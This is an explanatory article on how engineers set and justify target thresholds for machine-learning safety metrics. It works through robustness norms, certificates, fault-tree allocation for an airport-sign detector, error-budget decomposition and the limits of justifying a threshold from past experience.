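# How target thresholds for machine-learning safety metrics are chosen and justified

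## What is a target threshold, and what in it needs justifying?

A target threshold is the value that a safety metric must reach, or must not exceed, for a system to be acceptable on that metric. A safety metric is a measured quantity used as evidence of whether a system is safe, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector misses or the size of the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier err. Engineers have many ways to measure such quantities but far fewer ways to decide what value is good enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that earlier work on performance and robustness requirements gave some reasons for its metrics and values, but explained little about how the values were chosen or how they follow from safety objectives.

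A classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera should still read "stop" as "stop" when rain, dirt, sensor noise or a vandal's sticker changes the picture a little. If the developer measures how large a change the classifier withstands and gets 2.3 in some unit, that number alone isn't enough to decide whether the car may go on the road. Someone has to set a threshold, such as 2 or 3, and defend it to a customer or regulator who may well ask why it isn't 2.5.

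### Where the threshold sits in a safety case

The defence usually goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, build such cases from claims (assertions about the system), evidence (facts) and arguments (the reasoning that connects them). A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer replaces it with narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute them. One standard way to do this is to define some aspect of a claim more precisely. For example, "the classifier is robust to small changes" might become "the classifier withstands every change up to size 2 on at least 95% of sign pictures".

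That step introduces the threshold, and it needs its own justification. Bloomfield and colleagues attach a side claim to each replacement, explaining why the narrower claim can stand in for the wider one. Test results can establish that the classifier withstands changes of size 2 on 95% of pictures, but not that these figures amount to robustness on a road. The same report calls a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", and its two kinds of defeater fit the two weak spots fairly well: the narrow claim itself and the inference from it to safety. A test in which only 90% of pictures pass would rebut the narrow claim. A reviewer who points out that ordinary road grime causes changes of size 4 would undercut the inference without disputing the test results.

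*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) insists that risk analysis establishes the threshold and the safety case then substantiates a claim that the system meets it, and it criticises AI developers for blurring these two roles. The automotive standard ISO 21448 uses the term "validation targets" for values that help to argue that a system meets its acceptance criteria. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adds that a convincing argument may need several validation targets for a single safety goal.

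### The operating point is a different number

Engineers also use "threshold" for a setting inside the model. The road-sign classifier computes a score for "stop", and the car treats the object as a stop sign if the score exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.7. This cut-off is the operating point. Lowering it to 0.5 makes the car catch more stop signs but also brake for more things that aren't stop signs. The developer may tune the operating point freely. A target threshold is a requirement on the results, such as missing no more than one stop sign in a thousand, and it should stay fixed during tuning.

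*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with lidar (laser ranging), uses separate symbols for the cut-off, τ, and the target limit, α. Its method takes α as an input and selects τ in one set of conditions. It then tests, in another set, whether a performance measure taken at τ stays within α. The target is "applicable" in the new conditions if the measure's whole confidence interval lies at or below α, "not applicable" if the whole interval lies above it, and "not determined" if the interval straddles it.

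### Minimum perturbation size

For the road-sign classifier a natural safety metric is the minimum perturbation size, the size of the smallest change to a picture that makes the output wrong. Treat the picture as a list of numbers x, let f(x) be the class that the model assigns to it, and let r be a list of changes, one for each number. For a picture that the model classifies correctly,

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

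The bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the same quantity in terms of a chosen distance ε. They call a model ε-robust at x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same class. They also warn that this definition covers only stability. A model that confidently reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign may keep making that mistake even when the picture changes considerably, so the formula above applies only to correct classifications. For a picture the model already gets wrong, one can set Δ to zero.

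For a linear classifier, Δ can be calculated exactly. Suppose a "picture" has just two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the model answers "stop" whenever the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive, so that w = (3, 4) and b = −5 in the usual notation. The score of x is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The inputs with score zero form a straight line, the decision boundary, and Δ is the distance from x to that line. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a well-known method for finding small adversarial changes, begins with this case. The shortest path from x to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and its length is the score divided by the length of w, which is 20/√(3² + 4²) = 20/5 = 4. The change is (−2.4, −3.2), and it lands on (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. Going any further in that direction flips the answer.

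That 4 is a Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. Robustness tests often use the largest-coordinate norm instead, which measures only the biggest change to any single number. Under this norm, changing both numbers by t counts the same as changing one by t, so the smallest attack that brings the score to zero lowers both equally. The score then falls by 7t and reaches zero at t = 20/7, about 2.86. A third norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. Under that norm, the smallest attack changes only the second number, which has the larger weight, and its size is 20/4 = 5.

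All three results come from one formula. A change that reaches the boundary must lower the score by 20, and Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can do: |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hence

Δ_p(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q,

with p = 2 for the Euclidean norm, p = ∞ for the largest coordinate and p = 1 for the sum. A target threshold of 3 would therefore accept this classifier on this input in the Euclidean norm and reject it in the largest-coordinate norm. The threshold means nothing until its author names the norm.

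The disagreement between the norms is worse for real pictures. A colour picture 32 pixels square holds 3,072 numbers, say between 0 and 1. Adding 0.03 to every number produces a faint haze. This change has size 0.03 in the largest-coordinate norm and 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66, in the Euclidean norm. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 produces one bright dot and has size 1 in both norms. The haze is therefore far smaller than the dot in the largest-coordinate norm but larger in the Euclidean norm. Neither norm measures whether a driver would notice the change. The sizes also depend on how the software stores brightness. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same haze has size 7.65 in the largest-coordinate norm.

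### Attacks give upper bounds, certificates give lower bounds

Deep networks have no such closed formula, so developers approximate the minimum with an attack, which searches for a change that causes misclassification. The DeepFool algorithm replaces the network near the current picture with a linear approximation, uses the linear formula to move the picture to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the class changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a final step that multiplies the change by 1.02 to make sure of the misclassification, and notes that the algorithm can work in several norms. The size of the change an attack finds is an upper bound on Δ, because a smaller change may also work. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why the algorithm may miss the smallest change and offers a method that finds smaller ones. A weak attack overestimates Δ, which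 makes the network look more robust than it is.

A certificate instead gives a lower bound, by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The approach that Brau and colleagues describe relies on the Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how much the score can move per unit of change in the input. In the linear example the score is 20 and L is 5 in the Euclidean norm, so no change smaller than 4 can bring the score to zero, and the certificate happens to equal the true distance. A developer who could prove only that L is at most 8 would get 20/8 = 2.5, which is a valid bound but lower than the true distance. Certificates for deep networks normally fall short in this way, because the quick way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers, and the product is usually much too large. Verification that always settles the question is possible in principle, but Brau and colleagues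 note that for a common type of network the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently as networks grow.

A certificate at or above the target threshold proves that the model meets it on that picture, and a successful attack below the threshold proves that it does not. Without either, the question stays open, as it can for most pictures of road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) studies attacks with small printed stickers, or patches, for which the budget is the size of the patch. PatchCleanser, an existing defence, covers parts of the picture with masks and certifies the answer if every pair of masks leads to the correct class. With normally trained models on GTSRB, a standard set of German traffic-sign pictures, it certified only 1.7–4.8% of the test images, while accuracy under actual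 adversarial patches was 72.8–74.6%. The paper's training method raised the certified share to 53.5–60.0% and accuracy under attack to 80.9–85.7%.

A developer with a target of 70% would pass the original defence on the attack figures but fail it by a very wide margin on the certificates. Part of the gap may come from weaknesses that the attacks missed, and part surely comes from the proof being too conservative, since a mask big enough to cover a sticker can also hide the digits on a speed limit sign. The size of each part can't be worked out from the two percentages alone.

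### From one picture to many

Δ is defined for a single picture, but a safety case needs a statement about all the pictures. Developers can report the mean, a low percentile, or robust accuracy at a fixed ε, which is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly after every change of size up to ε. These summaries can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A has a minimum perturbation size of 0.5 on two pictures and 6 on eight others, and model B has 3 on all ten. The means are 4.9 for A and 3 for B, so A looks better. At ε = 1, the robust accuracies are 80% and 100%, so B looks better. At ε = 4, they are 80% and 0%, so A looks better again.

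A requirement on robust accuracy is a requirement on a percentile of Δ. Requiring at least 95% robust accuracy at ε = 2 means requiring that no more than 5% of pictures have Δ of 2 or less. The developer has to justify the size of the change, the share of pictures and the norm. Published tests tend to fix the size of the change and report the share of pictures. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) attacked three image classifiers at ε = 0.03 and 0.05, values close to the customary ones, and found accuracy drops of over 40–50% at 0.05 under the stronger of its two attacks on GTSRB. Those drops are alarming if changes of 0.05 occur on the road or if someone might cause them, but the test does not show whether they do.

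Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe an industrial version of the procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai. Each requirement sets the maximum deviation allowed in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation, and the engineer must have it before testing starts. If the model slightly exceeds the limit, the process lets the engineer reduce the intensity until the deviation falls within tolerance. This is a sensible way to find out what a model withstands, but in an acceptance test it would let the engineer adjust the requirement to fit the model, unless something other than the test result had fixed the intensity.

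### Four choices inside one number

When a threshold is given as a single figure, readers can't see that the norm, the bound and the summary were all choices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) sorts such choices into four groups. The paper examines the EU AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but gives no figure, and uses software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, as its example.

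The choice of metric is the first thing that needs justifying. One skin-cancer app claimed 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. If two people in a thousand had the disease, it would score exactly 99.8%. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. A developer can give one kind of error more weight, but then has to state how many unnecessary check-ups equal one missed cancer, and some ethicists deny that any such number exists. For the road-sign classifier, accuracy likewise treats reading "stop" as "50" as no worse than reading "50" as "60". For robustness, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the developer must specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and against which changes ("robustness to what").

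The balance between metrics also needs justifying. A melanoma detector that catches more cancers usually sends more healthy people to the dermatologist. Developers often merge the two rates into an F-score, whose parameter β sets their relative importance in a way that is hard to interpret afterwards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that reporting the rates separately is more transparent, but the developer still has to choose a balance when setting a threshold for each. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an argument pattern for cases where several thresholds may be incomplete or may conflict. The safety case has to show that the system meets the relevant thresholds and justify how they are ranked or combined.

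The third group concerns measurement, especially which data the developer tests on and how to express the uncertainty of the result. When one patient contributes several photographs, splitting the data by patient rather than by photograph better estimates performance on new patients. The same applies to road signs, because a car's camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches. The choice between attack and certificate also belongs in this group, and the PatchCleanser figures give some idea of how much such a choice can change the result.

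The last thing to justify is the acceptance region itself. The developer must decide whether the model should match an average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require a model that replaces the dermatologist's check-up to do better than the dermatologist, while a tool that only adds to visits to a general practitioner might be held to a lower standard. The developer must also decide whether every subgroup has to pass, and how much of the uncertainty interval has to lie on the passing side of the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue from analysis and examples, and don't measure how often each choice changes a verdict. But their argument seems to imply that a threshold justified for one metric, one balance and one way of measuring needs a new justification when any of the three changes.

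Writing the threshold as a formula does not remove the problem either. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes to set the required robustness pass rate at

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ),

where τ_baseline is the level that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest tolerable loss, and τ_floor is a minimum from a published benchmark or a standard. With a floor of 80%, a claim of 92% and a tolerance of 5 points, the system must reach 87%. This is useful bookkeeping, because an auditor can see every input. But the provider declares both the claim and the tolerance, and a modest claim with a generous tolerance brings the requirement down to the floor. The floor then carries the whole weight, and it needs a reason of its own.

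### Four kinds of justification

Reasons for a threshold fall into four broad kinds. *Past experience* is what an existing system or human operators achieve. For example, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) reports that researchers have studied targets for self-driving cars ranging from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. *Industry consensus* is a standard, or a value that everyone in the field already uses. *Expert judgement* is a figure from people who know what the domain requires. *Experiment* is a measurement of where harm or failure begins. For instance, one could test which visual changes don't affect how well people read signs, and require the classifier to withstand those changes.

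The closest published counterpart is a note in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. The note lists three sources of risk acceptance criteria. The first is comparison with an existing system, where the threshold can be set above or below that system's current performance. The second is existing standards for safety-critical systems. The third is the views of stakeholders, including domain experts and users, which may draw on scientific understanding (such as vehicle dynamics), legal and ethical frameworks, personal experience, or lessons from the failures of similar systems.

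The first two sources closely match past experience and industry consensus. The third is wider than expert judgement because it includes users and covers law and ethics. A fourfold list that mentions only experts can easily leave out the people who bear the risk. AMLAS has no separate entry for experiment. It mentions scientific understanding and lessons from past failures only as possible support for an opinion, though those lessons could equally count as past experience. The kinds therefore overlap in practice, and a developer who cites an expert may really be citing an experiment second-hand. The distinction matters because an expert may be overconfident, while an experiment may have tested the wrong conditions.

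AMLAS also places these criteria at the level of the whole system. It takes acceptable risk targets from domain experts or regulation and translates them into requirements on the model. In one example, "identify pedestrians" becomes a requirement that the model's box around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The example does not include a derivation of the 10%. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the same gap for robustness. They say engineers still need to understand much better how a perception network's properties and defects affect the safety of the surrounding system before they can compute precise bounds on how resilient the network must be.

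## Can a threshold be calculated from a limit on harm?

A threshold can sometimes be calculated from a limit on harm. The engineer starts with a limit on how often the whole system may cause harm, works out which failures of its parts would lead to that harm, and gives each part a share of the limit. The engineer then turns the model's share into a threshold for a safety metric. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai does this for a network that detects airport signs. He believes he is the first to do it systematically for a machine-learnt model.

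### Sharing out the limit

Aviation engineers call the limit a quantitative safety objective, an upper bound on the average probability of a harmful event. They divide it among components using a fault tree, a diagram with the harmful event at the top and failures of single components at the bottom, joined by logic gates. If either of two failures is enough to cause the event above them, the probability of that event is roughly the sum of their probabilities. If both are needed and they are independent, it is the product. Suppose a warning may fail no more than once in 1,000 flights, and a fault in either the camera or the display would silence it. The engineer could allow each of them 5 failures in 10,000 flights, or allow the camera 9 and the display 1. Both splits stay within the limit, so the fault tree can't be used to choose between them.

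Aviation practice applies this arithmetic to hardware only. Software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so engineers assign it no failure probability. They assign a development assurance level instead, which sets how rigorous the development process must be. A trained network is just as deterministic. Pai gets round this by placing the randomness in the inputs:

Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · Pr(x),

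where 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often x turns up in use. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, defend the same move on practical grounds. Learned components very probably contain faults that nobody has found, and good methods exist for estimating how often such faults will come into play.

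### From a flight hour to a single image

Pai's example is a system that scans the ground ahead of a taxiing aircraft for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas, and alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The full system can also brake, but he leaves braking out of the example. The pilot still has to look for the signs, so a missing alert removes only an extra layer of protection. The safety assessment rates this failure as minor, and US guidance for small aeroplanes sets an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor failures.

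That rating depends on how the network is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector in several roles. When it only informs the pilot, its failures are minor. When it feeds the system that steers the aircraft autonomously, it may need one of the two most demanding assurance levels. More severe failures must also be less probable, so the same network could face very different thresholds in two aircraft.

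The fault tree sets an allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. For ease of comparison, Pai takes this allowance from an earlier study of the same braking system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). An aircraft encounters an average of two No Entry signs per flight, so he halves the allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which he states per taxi operation.

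The detector gets 12 images on each approach to a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. The number 12 follows from the aircraft's motion. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.43 metres per second, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. If detection has to begin at 85 metres, about 19 metres remain for detection, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds.

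With 6 detections enough for a confirmation, the system misses the sign when at least 7 of the 12 images fail. If each image fails with probability p, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives

Pr(sign missed) = Σₖ₌₇¹² C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) counts the ways to choose which k images fail. For p = 0.1 the term for exactly 7 failures is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other terms raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. Repeating the calculation for nearby values gives the following picture.

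| Miss probability per image | Probability of missing the sign | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 |
| 0.13 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 |

The limit is 0.124 because the system would miss its objective at 0.13 and meet it with room to spare at 0.12. Given the objective, the 12 images, the rule of 6 and independent failures, a developer can explain to a customer why the limit isn't 0.15.

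In testing, Pai requires a figure of 0.1 from the detector, which is less well justified than 0.124. He selects it as a convenient value below 0.124 and later uses part of the gap as an allowance for sampling error when he calculates how many test images the developer needs. The gap is sensible, but 0.11 would also have met the objective, and the formula gives no reason to prefer 0.1.

A missed sign takes at least seven missed images, so its probability grows almost as the seventh power of p. A small increase in p therefore makes a missed sign much more likely, but even a tenfold disagreement about the objective at the top of the tree moves the threshold by less than half its value. If the detector's allowance were ten times stricter, the maximum p would fall from 0.124 to about 0.087, and if it were ten times laxer, the maximum would rise to about 0.18.

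The confirmation rule has a comparable effect. The formula would allow p to reach about 0.17 if 5 detections confirmed a sign, and about 0.08 if 7 were needed (Pai reads slightly higher values from a graph). If false alarms didn't matter, a single detection would be enough, and p could be 0.49. Requiring more detections guards against false alarms, but Pai assumes that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign and leaves false alarms to future work. He says this makes the current requirements more optimistic than they should be. Pai therefore does not derive the rule of 6 detections from a limit on harm.

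The calculated threshold also depends on the mathematical model. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, with little justification, to set the maximum miss probability at 0.19 with a rule of 5 detections. For those values, the binomial formula gives a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of missing the sign, twice the objective.

One of Pai's own requirements also seems to come from convention rather than from the safety objective. He sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for the 12 images by taking the mean number of misses at p = 0.1, adding one standard deviation and dividing by 12. The margin of one standard deviation does not follow from the fault tree. The resulting limit allows two misses but not three, yet a detector with independent misses at exactly p = 0.1 would miss three or more images on about 11% of approaches while still comfortably meeting the safety objective.

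### Twelve images of the same sign

This calculation depends mostly on the independence assumption. The camera takes all 12 images of the same sign within little more than a second, in the same light and through the same windscreen or lens cover, so if low sun hides the sign in the first image, it probably also hides it in the twelfth.

In the extreme case, all 12 images succeed or fail together. At p = 0.1, the system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective. The additional images don't reduce the miss rate, so the per-image threshold would have to be 0.0002 instead of 0.124.

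A milder and more realistic case is nearly as bad. Suppose that on 1 approach in 100 the sign is dirty and the detector misses it in 80% of images, while on the other 99 it misses the sign in 9.3% of images. The average miss probability is still 0.1, so the detector passes. But on almost every approach to a dirty sign it misses at least 7 images, so the overall probability of missing a sign is about 1 in 100, nearly 50 times the objective.

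Pai concedes that the images form a correlated series, so the condition for the binomial formula does not hold. In defence, he says he uses the formula only to specify the requirements, which developers must verify on realistic, correlated data. The requirements include the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on missed signs as well as the limit of 0.1 on missed images. He also argues that independent random failure lies between a perfect detector and one that always fails, and that requirements derived from it meet the objective by construction.

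This defence protects the system if the developer tests the limit on missed signs, since a test on whole approaches would expose misses that cluster. It gives less support to the per-image figure of 0.1. "By construction" means only that the numbers agree within the binomial model. The detector with the dirty signs also lies between the perfect one and the one that always fails, yet it does far worse than it would if its misses were independent. A developer who wants the per-image figure to be enough without the test on whole approaches has to measure how strongly misses cluster and include that in the calculation, or limit the clustering directly. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* includes a maximum number of successive errors among the requirements that one can place on a model.

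### Dividing one target among several sources of error

Pai's calculation ends with the detector's error rate in use. Kläs and colleagues start at about that point and divide the allowed error rate further, because the failure rate measured in testing differs from the failure rate on the road. Their example is a car that must recognise stop signs in Germany. They set an illustrative target of 0.002 for the probability that the network overlooks a stop sign and the component raises no doubt about its answer. They also require 99.99% confidence in the test statistics, so a test on 100,000 images must produce fewer than 149 such misses, rather than the 200 that a rate of 0.002 would imply.

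The car may leave Germany, or the authorities may redesign the signs. Kläs and colleagues put the probability of such use outside the intended scope at 0.0005 and assume the worst, that the network always fails there. A runtime monitor works in the developer's favour. If it flags 85 of about 200 misses in a test, they credit it with catching 30% of misses, which is the lower confidence limit. A GPS check also helps, because it can tell when the car has crossed a border. They assume that foreign trips make up half of the out-of-scope cases and that GPS catches 99% of those, or 49.5% of the total. Their formula combines these pieces:

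p_unsafe ≤ p_test (1 − p_out − p_monitor) + p_out (1 − p_GPS).

Setting the left side to 0.002 gives p_test ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30), or about 0.0025.

The test labels can also be wrong. Kläs and colleagues assume in their example that one label in a thousand is wrong and that every wrong label hides a real miss, so they lower the permitted rate by a further 0.001.

| Evidence counted | Permitted test failure rate | With 0.1% wrong labels |
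|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Plus use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Plus runtime monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Plus GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The target is 0.002 in every row, but the test team's threshold varies fivefold. A network with a test failure rate of 0.0022 fails if the developer counts only testing, but passes if the developer also counts the monitor and GPS check and assumes the labels are perfect. The decomposition is useful because it expresses each assumption as a number that a reviewer can challenge.

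Some of those numbers are much less certain than the test result. Developers usually can't estimate the probability of out-of-scope use from statistics alone, so Kläs and colleagues combine fleet data with deliberately pessimistic estimates from experts. They recommend installing more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but consider it questionable to count any benefit from these detectors in the calculation. Developers have no representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so they can't measure how much of it such a detector would catch.

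### Building the failure probability from below

A derived limit on the failure probability is useful only if the developer can estimate that probability for the actual model. Dong, Huang and colleagues propose a way to do so in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the model gets wrong, and weight each cell by how often inputs fall into it during use:

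λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Here λᵢ is the error rate in cell i, and Opᵢ is the cell's weight in the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in real use. The result, λ, is the probability that a random input is misclassified.

In one example, each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the authors divided the square of possible inputs into 250 × 250 cells. The plain average of the cell error rates was about 0.0030. Weighting the cells by use raised the estimate to 0.0049, because inputs were most common near the border between the classes, where the model also made most of its mistakes. The ordinary test error was 0.018. A target of 0.01 would therefore reject this model on its test error but accept it on λ.

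The paper reports a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899 for λ, which doesn't match its own formula and variance. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and with the printed variance of 0.000004 that would put the bound near 0.009. One of the printed figures seems to be mislabelled or miscalculated, and the difference would determine whether a developer meets a target of 0.005.

The method rests on seven explicit assumptions, including that every cell has a single correct answer, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify in practice. Images are also difficult to handle because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For an underwater vehicle whose images hold 256 × 256 × 3 numbers, Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8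 numbers, estimate the profile in that compressed form and check only a sample of cells. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* states that nobody can characterise the profile perfectly for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

### Why a minimum perturbation size is harder to derive

A limit on harm is a frequency, whereas the minimum perturbation size Δ is a distance. To calculate Δ from the limit, the developer needs to know how often perturbations of each size occur.

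Let S be the size of the change that rain, dirt or noise makes to a randomly chosen picture. Suppose the classifier reads all clean pictures correctly and withstands every change smaller than d. A cautious developer could assume that every change of size d or more causes an error. The error probability is then at most Pr(S ≥ d), and the target for d is the value that brings this bound down to the model's allowed error probability.

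Suppose that the probability of a change of size d or more is Pr(S ≥ d) = 2⁻ᵈ. An allowance of 0.1 for this probability requires d = 3.3. If the probability is 1/(1 + d) instead, the same allowance requires d = 9, although under both formulas half of all changes exceed size 1. For an allowance of 0.0002, the two thresholds are 12.3 and 4,999. The formulas give similar probabilities for small changes but differ in how often large changes occur, and the developer will have the fewest observations of large changes.

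The cautious assumption is also much too strict for accidental changes. The linear classifier in the previous section had a Euclidean Δ of 4, but a change of size 5 in a random direction would flip its answer only about a fifth of the time, because the change has to point within 37 degrees of the most damaging direction. The gap grows with the number of inputs. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a random change would have to be about 55 times as large as Δ to flip the answer even one time in six. Real dirt doesn't change the inputs in a random direction, so these figures only illustrate why Δ may be of little use for predicting the effects of ordinary wear and weather. A deliberate attacker can find the most damaging direction, but no operational profile shows how often that will happen.

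Dong and colleagues make a similar criticism of worst-case measures, which record only whether some damaging change exists within a given distance. They prefer to measure the proportion of changes that are damaging, since every practical application tolerates some risk. Their work does suggest a ceiling for a perturbation target. If pictures of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a classifier cannot be both correct and constant over a distance greater than r around all of them. They report that r is normally 3 to 7 times the distance used in robustness tests. This leaves a wide range below the ceiling, and class separation does not justify choosing any particular value within it.

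Pai doesn't derive a robustness threshold, but he suggests that future work could split the detector's allowance of 0.124 between robustness failures and ordinary errors on unfamiliar images. Whoever does this will have to decide how much to allot to each, like the engineer who divides a limit between a camera and a display.

### The number at the top

A calculation like Pai's derives the model's threshold from several assumptions about its surroundings, and each assumption needs support from past experience, consensus, expert judgement or experiment. Airport records could support the figure of two signs per flight. Test drives past real signs could show how misses cluster. The objective of 10⁻³ comes from regulatory guidance, and aviation's targets are themselves based on accident rates that people once found acceptable.

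Kläs and colleagues describe two ways to set the top-level target. A developer can take it from an existing standard, where it was derived from minimum endogenous mortality, the principle that a new system must not noticeably add to the risk of death in the group with the lowest natural death rate. Or the developer can require a positive risk balance, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes. They pair the target with a separate duty to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This duty is meant for cases where the target is easy to meet, such as a system that warns about a danger people have always lived with. Even a warning that often fails would be better than none, so the target could be very lax, and a developer who looked only at the target might leave faults in place that would take little effort to remove.

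Dong and colleagues carry out nearly the whole procedure for their underwater vehicle. They identify hazards, trace how a misclassified object could bring the vehicle too close to an oil rig or a wind turbine, and draw the fault tree. They propose using the average performance of the human divers and remote operators who do the work now as the number at the top of the tree. They give no value because historical data on that performance are lacking, and they urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting such data.

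## When does past experience justify a threshold?

Dong and colleagues could not put a number at the top of their fault tree because they lacked historical data on how human divers and remote operators perform. If such data showed, for example, that operators let an underwater vehicle come too close to a structure once in 2,000 missions, the developer could require the autonomous vehicle to do no worse and justify that threshold by the operators' record. The operators would then be the reference system, meaning the existing system or human performance against which the developer judges the new one.

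This argument works only if the operators' record was acceptable, the new vehicle will do the same work in the same conditions, a close approach is equally harmful whoever is steering, and one in 2,000 is a reliable measurement. If any of these premises is false, one in 2,000 may still be a sensible target, but the operators' record doesn't justify it.

### Testing the premises on a learned model

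An old system's continued use doesn't show that its safety record was acceptable, because people may not have examined the record or may have tolerated it for lack of anything better. Learned models also tend to have short records. Suppose a car maker retrains its road-sign classifier every six months and wants to cite five years without a serious accident. Those five years cover ten classifiers, none with more than six months of service.

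The assumption that a new system will be used in the same way as the old one is even easier to violate. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a safety claim holds only for a particular system, role, environment and set of hazards. A change of role can matter more than a change in the model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that machine learning is now common in medical imaging, where it advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, but that developers of many safety-critical systems have to assure safety without human intervention. Suppose an imaging tool misses 10% of cancers and a doctor who checks the same images catches four-fifths of those. Patients then face a miss rate of 2%. If a developer cited this record to justify a 10% threshold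 for a tool that works alone, five times as many cancers would be missed. For the same reason, Hawkins and colleagues would set the error rates for a cancer-screening model by considering both how well human experts perform and how much checking is in place.

Aviation regulators accept service history, but under demanding conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets these out for large aeroplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A manufacturer that relies on the history of a similar system should list the differences between the two and explain why the history still applies. For the most severe failures of complex systems, the manufacturer must also show that the older design complied, which typically requires access to all of its design data. A list of differences is less informative for two neural networks, because comparing millions of weights doesn't show which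 signs the new one will misread. The developer would probably have to test both networks to establish that they are similar.

The same score may also correspond to a different harm in a new system. Suppose an old and a new road-sign classifier both withstand every image change up to size 2.3. When larger changes fool them, the old one reads "50" as "60" and the new one reads "stop" as "give way". A threshold of 2.3 taken from the old classifier would accept the new one, even though its failures are much more dangerous.

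The old figure may also be inaccurate. If the 2.3 came from a weak attack, a stronger one might show that the old classifier withstood changes only up to 1.6. The developer would then be requiring the new classifier to be more robust than the old one ever was. Human drivers have no comparable figure unless someone runs a perception experiment, so developers usually compare models with people on misses or crashes.

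### Where aviation's 10⁻⁹ comes from

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is probably the best-known threshold that regulators took from past experience. It applies to each catastrophic failure condition, which is a failure or combination of failures that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft.

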